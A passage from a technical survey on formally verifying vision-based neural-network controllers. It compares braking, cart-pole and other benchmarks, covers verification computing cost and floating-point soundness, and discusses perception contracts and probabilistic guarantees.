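| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

The grayscale result clearly improves on that of Cai and colleagues, who left 38.7% unresolved. One technical gap is that Akinwande and colleagues don't claim the bounds are safe against rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, though they record differences between two levels of precision to detect such errors.

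Backward analysis verified 3,774 cells. A simple calculation with the published constants gives about 3,770 cells from which the car stops in time without braking, even from the fastest and closest state in the cell. Because the two counts are so close, these are very likely the same cells. If so, the images don't affect the verdict for those cells, and any controller would pass.

All 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues verified at 20 Hz are among the 3,774 that are safe without braking, so their proof at that frequency may show little about the perception network. At 10 Hz they verified 5,739 cells, and at least about 2,000 of those must depend on braking to be safe.

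On this reading, the proof by Akinwande and colleagues tests the network in the other 2,762 verified cells, where the car has to brake in response to what it sees. This result is much stronger than the earlier one, though it covers only about a quarter of the grid.

The colour result looks weaker. The physics is the same as in the grayscale system, so about 3,770 of the 4,677 verified cells should again need no braking. The perception network therefore matters in roughly 900 verified cells, while twice that many cells are unresolved. The procedure has analysed only three of those unresolved cells so far.

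### What is left for unrolling

Symbolic analysis decided three cells in the grayscale system and none so far in the colour system. Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why it contributes so little.

This may be partly because it received only the cells that less computationally demanding methods had failed on. The counts show which analysis settled each cell, but others might have been able to settle it too. In the published order, for example, backward analysis comes last, but forward analysis should already prove every cell that needs no braking, because the largest possible speed falls by at least 0.127 m/s per step whatever the network does. The actual run probably used a different order or attributed cells to analyses differently.

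I think the more important reason is that unrolling mainly solved a problem created by the grid. Rounding can add up to 60 cm of distance at every step, or 143 m over 238 steps. Joining three periods cuts the number of roundings to a third, while carrying the limits forward unrounded removes them. Forward analysis and splitting then settled 2,759 cells without joining any steps.

Carrying a box forward still loses information because it discards how the state variables are related, but how much this matters depends on the system. Geng and colleagues measured the effect over 20 steps by giving the verifier a nearly exact range of actions at each step, so that only its handling of the motion added slack. For the braking car, the cart with the pole and the car in the valley, the computed sets were typically 1.01 to 1.47 times as wide as the true ones. For the pendulum, they were 4.6 times as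 wide after one second.

Unrolling could therefore still be useful where position is closely linked to speed or heading, as it is for a pendulum or a steered aircraft. In taxiing, it reduced the invariant set from 383 cells to 240, although some of that reduction came from rounding less often.

Dropping the grid also means that the verifier can no longer compute each cell's successors once and reuse them, and it loses the simple test for an invariant set. Braking doesn't need that test because every run ends within 11.9 seconds, but an aircraft that has to stay on the runway needs either the test or another way to show that the set has stopped growing. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet run their procedure on such a system.

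## State dimension and dynamics

A grid with $N$ divisions of each of $n$ state variables has $N^n$ cells. Taxiing and braking both have two state variables, so 100 divisions of each give 10,000 cells. With three variables there would be a million cells, and with four, 100 million. A free-flying aircraft has 12 variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), which would give $10^{24}$ cells.

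A verifier could limit a four-dimensional problem to 10,000 cells by dividing each variable into only ten parts. Each cell in the braking problem would then span 6 m by 3 m/s, and the grayscale proof already required splitting some cells with a hundredth of that area into as many as 144 pieces. Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions. All the camera proofs with three or four variables have started from small initial sets.

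### Variables missing from the picture

The number of state variables is only a rough guide to how hard a system is to verify, because some variables don't show in the image and some may start at a single fixed value.

| System | State variables | State variables the camera model takes as inputs | Variables that vary at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Braking, standard (GAN) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
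| Cart with pole | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Braking, four variables | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Geng and colleagues verified the two four-variable systems with their camera model, which draws one image per state. The cart starts between 0 and 0.6 m along its track, moving at up to 0.2 m/s in either direction. The pole initially leans by 0.06 to 0.12 radians (3.4° to 6.9°) and turns at up to 0.2 radians per second in either direction. The pole must not lean more than 12° during the next 20 steps. The image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not their speeds.

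The braking car's starting distances (6 to 8 m) and speeds (6 to 6.4 m/s) cover an area of about four or five cells of the standard grid. The car decelerates at 0.3 to 0.55 m/s² without braking, and its brakes add 8 to 10 m/s² at full strength. These two constants represent road friction and brake wear. They add two dimensions to the starting set but do not change as the car moves.

The constants still affect the images indirectly. A car with weaker brakes is closer to the obstacle a few steps later, so the camera takes a different picture and the controller may give a different command. A verifier therefore can't check only the weakest brakes and assume stronger ones are safer.

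Geng and colleagues don't take advantage of the fact that hidden variables don't affect the image. Their controller computes each command from a single image, so the command depends only on the two variables that determine the image. Bounds on the networks for a 100×100 grid of those two variables could be reused for all 100 million four-variable cells, and only the equations of motion would have to be evaluated separately in each cell. The work of bounding the networks would then grow with the number of visible variables instead of the full state dimension.

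### Choosing which variable to cut

Halving all four variables of a cell produces 16 smaller cells, and most of those cuts may do little to tighten the bounds. Geng and colleagues cut one variable at a time. Their procedure, action-guided splitting, works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from random starting states and fit a Gaussian process to their safety margins. This statistical model predicts the margin anywhere in the starting set and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
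2. Rank the waiting cells by their volume and by how likely a verdict looks, and take the first.
3. If the predicted margin is too uncertain to tell its sign, split the cell at once. Otherwise, compute the reachable sets over all 20 steps. The cell counts as resolved if the bounds prove that every run meets the requirement, or that every run breaks it.
4. If the cell is still unresolved and the predicted margin changes sign inside it, the cell probably contains both good and bad starting states. Cut it along the variable that changes the predicted margin most.
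5. If the predicted sign is the same throughout, the bounds are probably too loose. For each variable $d$, simulate one run from the centre of each half that a cut would create, and add up the differences between the commands in the two runs:

$$S_d=\sum_{t=0}^{19}\big|C(\hat P(s_t^{(1)}))-C(\hat P(s_t^{(2)}))\big|$$

6. Cut along the variable with the largest $S_d$, and return to step 2 until the time runs out.

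The predictions determine only the order of the cells and the position of the cuts, so a bad prediction wastes time but can't make a verdict unsound.

The score covers the whole run because a hidden variable has no effect on the first frame. A cart moving at 0.2 m/s looks the same there as a stationary one. One step later it has moved 4 mm, and after 20 steps at that speed it would have moved 8 cm.

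The table shows how much of the starting set stayed unresolved after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. All the rows use the same linear bounds.

| Splitting rule | Cart with pole | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every variable, largest cells first | 27.46% | 87.21% |
| Halve every variable, ranked by the predictions | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Halve the widest variable | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Cut where the predicted margin changes most | 63.36% | 60.96% |
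| Cut where the current command changes most | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| Action-guided splitting | 8.18% | 55.55% |

On the cart-pole system, halving every variable left an unresolved share of 21.88%, and action-guided splitting with the same ranking reduced it to 8.18%. Splitting only the widest variable achieved about 4 of those 14 percentage points, so most of the gain came from choosing the variable well.

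The rule based on the predicted margin did badly because the cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole falls. Only 6% of its splits were on speed, compared with 34% for the action-guided rule. The rule based on the current command never split on speed, because the current image doesn't show it.

For this system, the procedure can split each variable's starting range into cells as small as 1/64 of its width. A uniform grid of cells that small would have 16.8 million cells, but the procedure needed only about 11,800 reachability calculations. This makes four dimensions feasible for a small starting set, although the number of cells can still grow exponentially if the bounds stay loose everywhere. On the two-variable systems, action-guided splitting resolved about as much as the best simpler rules.

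The braking car stayed mostly unresolved even though the action-guided rule made 53% of its splits on the two constants. The requirement may be part of the reason, since it is stricter than in the standard benchmark. The car must not hit the obstacle and must be within 3.5 m of it after 2 seconds. The computed range of final distances therefore has to fit into a 3.5 m window, and the starting distances alone span 2 m. In simulation, about 80% of the starting states met the requirement, so the main problem is loose bounds.

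### What nonlinear motion adds

Linear bounds lose no precision on the standard braking car's motion, which is linear. They lose some once the brake strength varies, because the deceleration then contains the product of two uncertain quantities, the brake strength and the command.

In taxiing, the bounds on the tangent of the steering angle were infinite because the first rough limits on the angle went past 90°. With angles in degrees, the steering law gives 90° only for extreme estimates, such as a position 60 m from the centreline of the 20 m wide runway combined with a heading error of 104°. The infinite result therefore came from very loose bounds on the networks, not from the aircraft's actual motion.

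The linear approximation that Cai and colleagues used instead encloses each equation of motion $f$, around the centre $z^*$ of the current set, in

$$f(z)\in f(z^*)+A\,(z-z^*)+L$$

where $A$ holds the slopes at the centre and $L$ is an interval that covers the approximation error. For the aircraft's sideways position, this error is at most

$$\tfrac12\,v\,\Delta t\,|\sin\theta|\,(\theta-\theta^*)^2$$

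for the headings $\theta$ in the set. The aircraft moves 25 cm per motion step. Within one grid cell near a heading of 10°, the formula gives an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Even for headings from −10° to 10°, it gives only about 0.7 mm per step. Curvature adds almost nothing here, and the linear form preserves the link between heading and steering angle, which matters far more.

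Linear motion can also make the computed sets too large if the verifier encloses every set in an axis-aligned box. Suppose the motion turns the two-variable state by 45° around the origin at each step. An axis-aligned square of starting states returns to its original position after eight steps. But the box around the turned square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, and each later box grows by the same factor, so after eight steps the computed box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

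This probably helps explain why the motion alone made the pendulum's computed sets 4.6 times too wide, far more than the cart-pole's. The pendulum starts at 4.5 to 5 radians per second and swings through a large angle in one second, while the pole turns only a little in 0.4 seconds. The pendulum's sets widened more even though the cart-pole's equations look much harder, with sines, cosines and a squared rotation rate in one fraction.

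### Controllers that read the state directly

Systems without a camera show how state dimension and dynamics affect verification, separately from the effect of images. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six tools on the 12 closed-loop test problems from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). They first converted the continuous dynamics to fixed time steps, so their running times are not official competition results, and a tool may do better or worse on the original problems.

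Their own tool, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear part of the motion between two planes. In a simple model of a car, for example, one such part is the speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER lays a grid of points $p$ over the current ranges of speed and heading, and gives each point a lower value $L(p)$ chosen so that the surface through these values stays below the true function. For any slopes $a$, the lower plane is then

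$$a\cdot x+b,\qquad b=\min_p\big(L(p)-a\cdot p\big)$$

The minimum sets the plane just low enough to stay below every lower value. An upper plane works the same way. The planes are valid for any slopes, so the tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds. It then propagates bounds through the planes as it does through the layers of a network, which preserves the relationship between states and commands. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the range of a state variable in two, at the start or at a later step, and fits new planes to each part.

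The table lists the eight problems whose requirements appear to hold, with times for CLIPPER and its closest competitor, CORA. CLIPPER ran on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card.

| System | State variables | Time horizon | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 steps, 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 20 steps, 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
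| Simple car | 4 | 50 steps, 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot, standard controller | 4 | 30 steps, 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Robot, robust controller | 4 | 30 steps, 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 steps, 3 s | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 steps, 40 s | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 steps, 5 s | no proof | no proof |

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and the robot, whose sets of states turn as the heading changes. CORA represents these sets with shapes that can have slanted sides, while CLIPPER uses upright boxes and compensates by splitting. But CORA produced no proof for attitude control, and Akinwande and colleagues think its method requires too much computation as the number of variables and the size of the network increase.

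The largest systems with a proof have six state variables. CLIPPER also computed the reachable sets of a 12-variable airplane over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, but the airplane does not meet its requirement, so the requirement could not be proved. The number of variables again overstates how much the initial state varies. Only six of the 12 variables start from a range of values for the airplane and the quadrotor, and only two of the four for the robot.

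None of the six tools could verify the docking spacecraft, although it has only four variables and linear dynamics. It can start anywhere in a square 36 m wide, with a range of speeds in each direction, and its controller has 512 hidden units. A large starting set can evidently make verification fail even without a camera or nonlinear dynamics.

The other starting sets can be very small. The simple car starts in a square 5 cm wide, with a heading range of 0.01 radians and a speed range of 0.01 m/s. Covering one square metre of positions, every heading and all speeds up to 2 m/s would take about 50 million boxes of this size. At CORA's 13.3 seconds per box, verifying them all would take about 21 years on one machine. Larger boxes might work in many places, but the exponential growth isn't specific to cameras.

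### How much slack comes from motion and how much from images

Geng and colleagues' test with nearly exact commands also shows how much of the slack comes from the camera model and controller. The table gives the average share from these two components, with the width of the starting box as a percentage of the full starting range.

| Width of the starting box | Cart with pole | Car in valley | Pendulum | Braking car |
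|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 38% | 46% | 62% |
| 3% | 68% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

The networks cause most of the slack except in the smallest boxes, where the images barely change and the linear bounds are nearly exact, so the motion matters more.

These shares probably overstate the networks' part somewhat. Loose bounds on the commands enlarge the next set of states, which also loosens the bounds computed from the equations of motion, and the method counts all of that extra looseness as the networks'. The test boxes also varied only the two variables that the camera model takes as inputs, even for the cart with the pole. If the speeds were uncertain too, the equations of motion might contribute more of the looseness.

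In the competition problems, which have no camera, Akinwande and colleagues found that most of the slack that mattered came instead from the motion. The simple car's controller has 500 units, but only seven were undecided in the first pass. CLIPPER could have split undecided units into cases, but it never did, because cutting the ranges of the state variables always had a higher estimated benefit.

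The same tool made much less progress on the standard braking benchmark, which has two state variables, linear motion and grayscale images. Akinwande and colleagues applied it to the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved, and it settled 1,116 of them. In 1,105 of those, the car stops in time even without braking, so no image analysis was needed. Bounding the networks settled only the other 11.

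The figure of 1,105 also supports the earlier estimate of how many cells are safe without braking. Adding it to the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified gives 3,774, the number that Akinwande and colleagues later verified by backward analysis.

Neither state dimension nor nonlinear motion can explain why the remaining 2,752 cells are hard to verify. The comparison with the competition problems is imperfect, since a braking run can last 238 steps and the competition runs last at most 50. But the perception network alone has 7,680 ReLU units, and the verifier also has to bound the camera model. The later procedure verified these cells with far more computing time and the option of splitting inside the networks.

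For the camera systems verified so far, the networks that produce and read the images are a greater obstacle to verification than the motion. This obstacle grows with the number of state variables, because loose network bounds force the verifier to use narrower cells. If images require cells ten times narrower in each variable than a controller that reads the state directly would, the number of cells rises 100-fold with two variables and 10,000-fold with four.

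## Computing cost

Every extra cell takes machine time, and the cost of a whole proof is roughly the product of four numbers:

$$\text{cost}\;\approx\;N^n\times r\times T\times c$$

Here $N^n$ is the number of cells, $r$ is the number of pieces the verifier has to analyse in an average cell, $T$ is the number of steps it follows each piece for, and $c$ is the time it takes to bound one step. The factors affect each other. For example, a faster but looser bounding method lowers $c$ and usually raises $r$.

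Geng and colleagues treated the cart-pole's starting set as a single cell. Their verifier analysed about 11,800 boxes within it over 20 steps each in 800 seconds, including 70 seconds of simulation. The remaining 730 seconds average about 3 milliseconds per box per step on an ordinary processor. The same bounding method took 40 milliseconds per step when they timed it on single boxes, so the longer runs probably processed many boxes together.

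The grid method of Cai and colleagues removes $T$ from the formula because the verifier bounds each cell once and reuses the result at every later step. With one control period per calculation, computing the braking grid took 125 hours, or 45 seconds for each of 10,000 cells. Those 45 seconds can include several queries, because the method first simulates runs to see which cells the car reaches next, then widens that range until the tool can prove that no state falls outside it.

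### Hours for the grid method

The table gives the machine time that Cai and colleagues reported, with the average per cell in brackets, calculated by division.

| Periods joined | Taxiing | Braking, convolutional | Braking, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 h (11 s) | 125 h (45 s) | 2,631 h (16 min) |
| 2 | 3,955 h (14 min) | 169 h (61 s) | 3,113 h (19 min) |
| 3 | – | 374 h (2.2 min) | 3,609 h (22 min) |

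Each figure is the total time on several machines with different processors and graphics cards, converted to time on a single machine, so small differences between the figures mean little.

Joining two periods multiplied the computing time for taxiing by 77 but added only 35% to the time for braking with a convolutional network. The taxiing proof uses the exact method for ReLU networks, which divides the inputs into pieces during the first period and can divide each piece again in the second copy of the network. About 80 pieces per cell after the first period would be enough to explain the increase. The braking proof uses bound propagation, which does not multiply the pieces in this way.

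A proof with three joined periods also needs the results for one and two periods, to rule out a collision in between. Cai and colleagues don't say whether their 374 hours include the time for those results. If not, the proof took 668 hours.

The reported 374 hours is for a controller running at 10 Hz. Akinwande and colleagues later quote the same figure alongside the 20 Hz results, for the 20 Hz version in their paper on the CLIPPER tool and for the whole benchmark in their paper on world models. The total may well be similar at both rates, because the grid and the networks are the same size. But the method verified more than twice as many cells at 10 Hz, so 374 hours works out to 3.9 minutes per verified cell at 10 Hz and 8.4 minutes at 20 Hz.

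### Easy and hard cells

The later braking proofs all ran on H100 graphics processors, which makes their times easier to compare.

| Part of the proof | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Grayscale, first 80% of cells | about 160 |
| Grayscale, last 20% of cells | about 880 |
| Grayscale, whole grid | 1,043 |
| Colour, so far (82% of cells resolved) | 550 |
| Colour, whole grid (projected) | about 3,600 |

In the grayscale system, the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified took less than 10 GPU-hours, or under 14 seconds each on average. The 3,868 cells they had left unresolved took about 1,030 GPU-hours, or 16 minutes each. Of these, 1,105 are safe without any braking. If those 1,105 took no longer per cell than the already verified ones, the rest averaged about 22 minutes.

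Cells are hard to verify when safety depends on the camera image and the margin is small. For example, at 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, a constant command of about 77% of full braking is barely enough. The verifier must then show that the network brakes at least that hard on average over about 60 images, and loose bounds on any of them use up the margin.

A cell that keeps failing can require up to 57 analyses, one for the first attempt and the rest for its divisions into 4, 16 and 36 pieces. Each analysis has about 60 steps, which makes about 3,400 bounds in total. If these took 22 minutes, each bound would take about 0.4 seconds, including several rounds of adjusting the slopes.

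This reconstruction is rough because Akinwande and colleagues don't break down the hours by type of analysis. Some of the time may have been avoidable. For example, symbolic analysis had a time limit of 3,600 seconds, presumably per cell, but decided only three cells.

The total computing time should also include failed attempts. The earlier braking experiments with CLIPPER took 120 H100-hours. The cells that are safe without braking needed only a stopping-distance calculation that takes microseconds, so nearly all of that time must have gone into bounding the networks. The bounding settled only 11 more cells, at about 11 GPU-hours each.

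The projection for the colour system is based only on the grayscale proof, which took about 6.5 times as long in total as its first 80%. Multiplying the colour run's 550 hours by 6.5 gives about 3,600 hours. The 1,825 unresolved cells would then take 100 minutes each on average. However, the colour run has tighter time limits, with 120 seconds for symbolic analysis and 300 seconds each for backward analysis and for splitting units inside the networks, so it might finish much sooner than projected and leave many cells unresolved.

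### The price of a third and fourth variable

At the easy-cell rate, a third state variable with 100 divisions would increase the computing time to about 3,700 GPU-hours, and a fourth would increase it to about 370,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume every cell is as easy as those where the car doesn't need to brake. The whole grayscale grid averaged 6.3 minutes per cell. At that rate, three variables would take about 104,000 GPU-hours and four about 10 million.

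Both calculations assume that every variable needs 100 divisions, that the networks and the time horizon stay the same, and that the new cells are no harder to verify than the old ones. The last assumption may be too optimistic. Dividing each side of a cell into six gives 36 pieces with two variables, 216 with three and 1,296 with four, so $r$, like the number of cells, grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the new variable also changes the image, the verifier has to bound a wider range of images in every cell.

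The actual amount of computation could also be much lower. A verifier can start with large cells and divide only those that fail, as Geng and colleagues did. Their mixed results with four variables suggest that this saves a lot of computation when large parts of the set are easy to prove, and much less when the bounds are loose everywhere.

### What more hardware can fix

Cells don't depend on each other, so a verifier can analyse them in parallel. A hundred H100s could finish the grayscale proof in about ten and a half hours if they shared the work evenly. A thousand could finish the three-variable case, estimated at 104,000 GPU-hours, in four or five days, but would need more than a year for four variables.

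The steps within a cell must run in order, because each one starts from the result of the last. The proof therefore takes a minimum time however many machines are used. At present that minimum is short compared with the total.

The original colour image generator needs more memory than one H100 has, and using a second H100 to work on another cell doesn't reduce the memory needed for each. Getting around this would require splitting a single calculation over several cards, or rewriting it to store fewer coefficients at once, which would probably take more computing time.

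Adding machines also improves precision less as the number of variables grows. Doubling the hardware allows cells that are 29% narrower in each direction with two variables, but only 16% narrower with four. Even at one microsecond per cell, a million machines would take about 30,000 years to check the $10^{24}$ cells needed for a free-flying aircraft.

A proof also covers only one set of network weights. The colour camera model takes about 30 seconds to train on an H100, while verifying the loop around it has taken 550 hours so far. A developer who retrains a network every week would need a large cluster to repeat a proof of this size each time.

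### The gap left by rounding

The grayscale and colour proofs compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that adding 1 to $2^{24}$ in this arithmetic and then subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1. Akinwande and colleagues switch off a faster mode that keeps even fewer digits and use 64-bit arithmetic for the final test of whether a bound is positive, but the bound may already be slightly wrong by then. If the computed minimum distance is a little above the true minimum, the result is no longer an over-approximation.

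Rounding probably has little effect here. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 60 are about 0.000004 apart, so rounding a distance of 60 m once shifts it by a few thousandths of a millimetre at most. Errors can build up over many operations and steps, but they would have to grow enormously to matter in a cell with a clearance of several centimetres. They matter more in cells with almost no clearance. However, a proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error, and the published results don't include one. Rounding has also caused verifiers to give wrong results before. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes techniques that efficiently found cases in which two verifiers were unsound.

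The standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) does this, but only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for faster analysis.

Verification can also account for rounding error on graphics processors. GPUPoly, the tool presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), does this by replacing each coefficient in its bounds with an interval. This doubles memory use, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out the standard optimized libraries for matrix arithmetic. If running time grew by the same ratio as the operations, the grayscale proof would take well over 2,000 GPU-hours. Any proof that fills more than half of a card's memory without intervals would no longer fit.

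Even when a verifier rounds carefully, the network it checks still differs from the one in the car. Most proofs are about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Its results can also depend on the order of additions, which may vary with the hardware and even from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. GPUPoly's bounds are meant to cover every possible order, but Szász and colleagues say they know of no method that is sound when the order varies at random, despite explicit claims to the contrary.

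These attacks show that a proof about the ideal network can't rule out different behavior once the network is installed. They were deliberate, so they don't show that an ordinary braking network would behave differently. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution, but the installed network would have to use it too.

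## Larger systems handled with weaker guarantees

Bounding a network over one cell can take minutes, but running it on one image takes milliseconds. Several groups have therefore analysed much larger systems by running the full network only on single images rather than on sets of images. One of these networks, the lane detector LaneNet, takes 512×256 colour images as input. Each image has 393,216 numbers, 128 times as many as a colour image in the braking benchmark. The resulting guarantees are weaker and vary widely between methods.

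### A proof that uses only the estimation error

Suppose a braking car's perception network estimates the distance $d$ to an obstacle with an error of at most $e = 1$ m, at all distances up to 60 m and all speeds up to 20 m/s. The rest of the controller, $g$, brakes fully whenever the estimate is 30 m or less and otherwise leaves the brakes off. The car moves as in the braking benchmark and starts between 30 and 60 m from the obstacle, at no more than 20 m/s.

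To check this loop, the verifier drops the camera and the network and lets the estimate $\hat d$ take any value that the error bound allows:

$$x_{k+1}\in\big\{\,D(x_k,\,g(\hat d\,)) \;:\; |\hat d-d_k|\le e\,\big\}$$

At a true distance of 29 m or less, the estimate can't exceed 30 m, so the brakes are fully on. The car covers at most 1 m per control period, so it is still more than 28 m away at the first control action after it reaches 29 m. From 20 m/s it needs 25.7 m to stop, which leaves at least 2.2 m. Between 29 and 31 m the brakes may be on or off, but braking early only slows the car sooner. The same calculation works for any $e$ up to about 3.2 m.

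The bound must hold wherever the car can go, so the proof must also show that the car stays inside the region where the error was limited to $e$. This is easy here because distance and speed only decrease.

The network's size affects only the tests that produce $e$, and each test image needs one ordinary run of the network. The number of state variables and the time horizon still matter. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets up the same check in continuous time, assuming the worst possible perception error and outside disturbance at every moment.

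### Bounds fitted to data

The difficulty is finding a true value of $e$. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) instead asked how much error the vehicle could tolerate. One of their two systems keeps a simulated electric car in its lane and has three state variables. LaneNet marks the lane pixels, and further steps fit curves to them and calculate the car's sideways distance and heading relative to the lane. The bound replaces this whole chain, including the curve fitting, which isn't a neural network.

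For each part of the state space, a regression on simulated data gives the centre of the bound, because the estimates may be consistently off in one direction. The safety requirement determines the bound's size, since the bound is the largest set of estimates around that centre that still keeps the car in its lane. CBMC, a tool that checks program code, then confirms that the controller is safe with any estimate in the set. In the braking example, this procedure would give the 3.2 m.

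Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet's estimates stay inside the set, without trying to prove that they always do. The share could exceed 90% when they used more pieces, a narrower range of conditions and a different form of the requirement. The match was poor in some parts of the state space. The proof therefore covers a car whose estimates always fall inside the set, but LaneNet's estimates sometimes fall outside it.

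Later work, including a 2023 paper by Astorga, Hsieh and others, calls such a bound a perception contract. A contract $M$ assigns a set of possible estimates to each state and must meet two requirements, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real estimates lie in $M(x)$ for every state $x$ in the region and every condition in a stated range. Correctness means that the loop is safe when $M$ replaces the camera and the network. Widening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

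*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a landing aircraft and a racing drone, which have 6 and 12 state variables. Both systems combine neural networks with other vision software, and Li and colleagues consider them far too complex for network verifiers. The aircraft approaches from 2,300 m away along a 3° slope. If a contract is too wide to prove a safe landing, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions, such as the direction of the light, and fits a new contract. It ends with either a range of conditions for which the proof works or a counterexample. It flagged a low sun as possibly unsafe.

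### How often a fitted bound holds

Li and colleagues fit the width of the contract so that a chosen share of the sampled estimates falls inside. If the share in $n$ samples is $\hat p$, the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p\;\ge\;\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. About 34,500 images are enough to bring the square root down to 1% with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Strictly, the formula requires a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, while the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A separate test set would remove that problem.

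A larger problem is that $p$ describes single images, while the proof covers a drive only if every estimate conforms. With $p = 99\%$ and independent violations, a braking run of 238 images would have only a 9% chance of containing no violations. A violation may not cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies to that run. If violations may not be independent, they must be rarer than about one image in 23,800 to guarantee a 99% chance that a run contains none. Confirming this rate with 99.9% confidence would take about 164,000 test images with no violations, drawn from the same mix of states the car meets in operation.

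Contracts can also help while the vehicle is moving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reversed the idea by predicting the likely error from the estimate, which is all the vehicle has during a drive. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a related method for a simulated car following another along a lane. For each estimate, a second network outputs the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true one.

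The tests covered three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers, using LaneNet to detect the lane and the object detector YOLOv8n to detect the car ahead. All 54 combinations were safe when the controller received the true state. With the real perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 runs safe, and those 33 runs took 2.8% longer on average.

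Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the proposed states always include the true one. On test data they included it 91.2% of the time, and all 12 runs that failed despite the correction violated this condition at some point. At that rate, most of the successful runs probably violated it too. Results also varied between controllers that used the same correction, with one recovering in all 15 bad-weather runs and another in only 6. The theorem therefore probably explains only a small part of the success. The experiment is good evidence that the method helps in practice, but only weak evidence that its guarantee applies.

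### Perception errors as probabilities

If the network misses the car ahead altogether, the distance error has no useful limit. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, therefore give such misses a probability. Their model switches randomly between detecting and missing the car and adds random noise to the measurements. They use it to prove that a cruise control system is stable, provided real errors follow the model.

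Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, assume less about the form of the errors and estimate their probabilities from data. Their main camera system is a car that has to climb out of a valley. A network estimates its position from a noisy grayscale image, while the controller receives the true speed. The method has four steps:

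1. Divide the two-variable state space into 1,008 tiles, take 100 images in each, and sort the position errors into 11 ranges.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each range. If 90 of 100 errors fall into one range, for example, the usual 95% interval for its probability runs from 82% to 95%.
3. Work out which tiles the car could reach next from each tile with each range of errors.
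4. Let a probabilistic model checker find the lowest chance of success that any probabilities within the intervals would allow.

Building the model took about five minutes on a laptop and produced roughly 23,000 transitions between tiles. The resulting guarantee has two layers:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{success})\ge 1-\beta\Big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner probability is the chance that a run succeeds, and the outer one accounts for the chance that the test images are unrepresentative. Unlike a proof with a worst-case bound, this guarantee allows some runs to fail.

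The published algorithm is weaker than the formula in some details. It corrects the confidence level for the 11 intervals within a tile but not for the 1,008 tiles, so $\alpha$ seems to apply to each tile separately. It also finds the next tiles by trying only the corners of the current one, so it could miss an action that the controller chooses only in the middle.

For two reported starting states, the guaranteed chance of reaching the top within 200 steps was 99.91%. In both, the car is already high on the slope and moving fast towards the goal. By the standard equations for this test system, it would reach the top in three or four steps even with the engine in full reverse. These two results therefore provide no evidence about the perception network, much like the braking cells where the car stops without using its brakes.

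Tile size matters here, as cell size does in the end-to-end proofs. In a simpler test with simulated position noise and no camera, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the clearest limitation of their method.

The method also checks whether the model still fits when conditions change. It collects new data and calculates how likely the new error probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. In the test without a camera, the result was 65% to 78% under unchanged conditions and zero under ten strongly shifted ones. These figures are medians over all tiles, so the fit could be much worse in up to half of them.

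### A small stand-in for the image controller

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues used no camera model in *Bridging Dimensions* (2023), which predates the camera model with one image per state. They started with convolutional controllers for the pendulum, the car in the valley and the cart with the pole. Each controller has 10 or 12 convolutional layers and reads a 64×64 image plus the speeds. They then trained small networks to give the same commands directly from the true state. These networks have two layers of 20 units, which existing tools for state-based controllers can handle. The training also kept their outputs from changing too quickly with the state.

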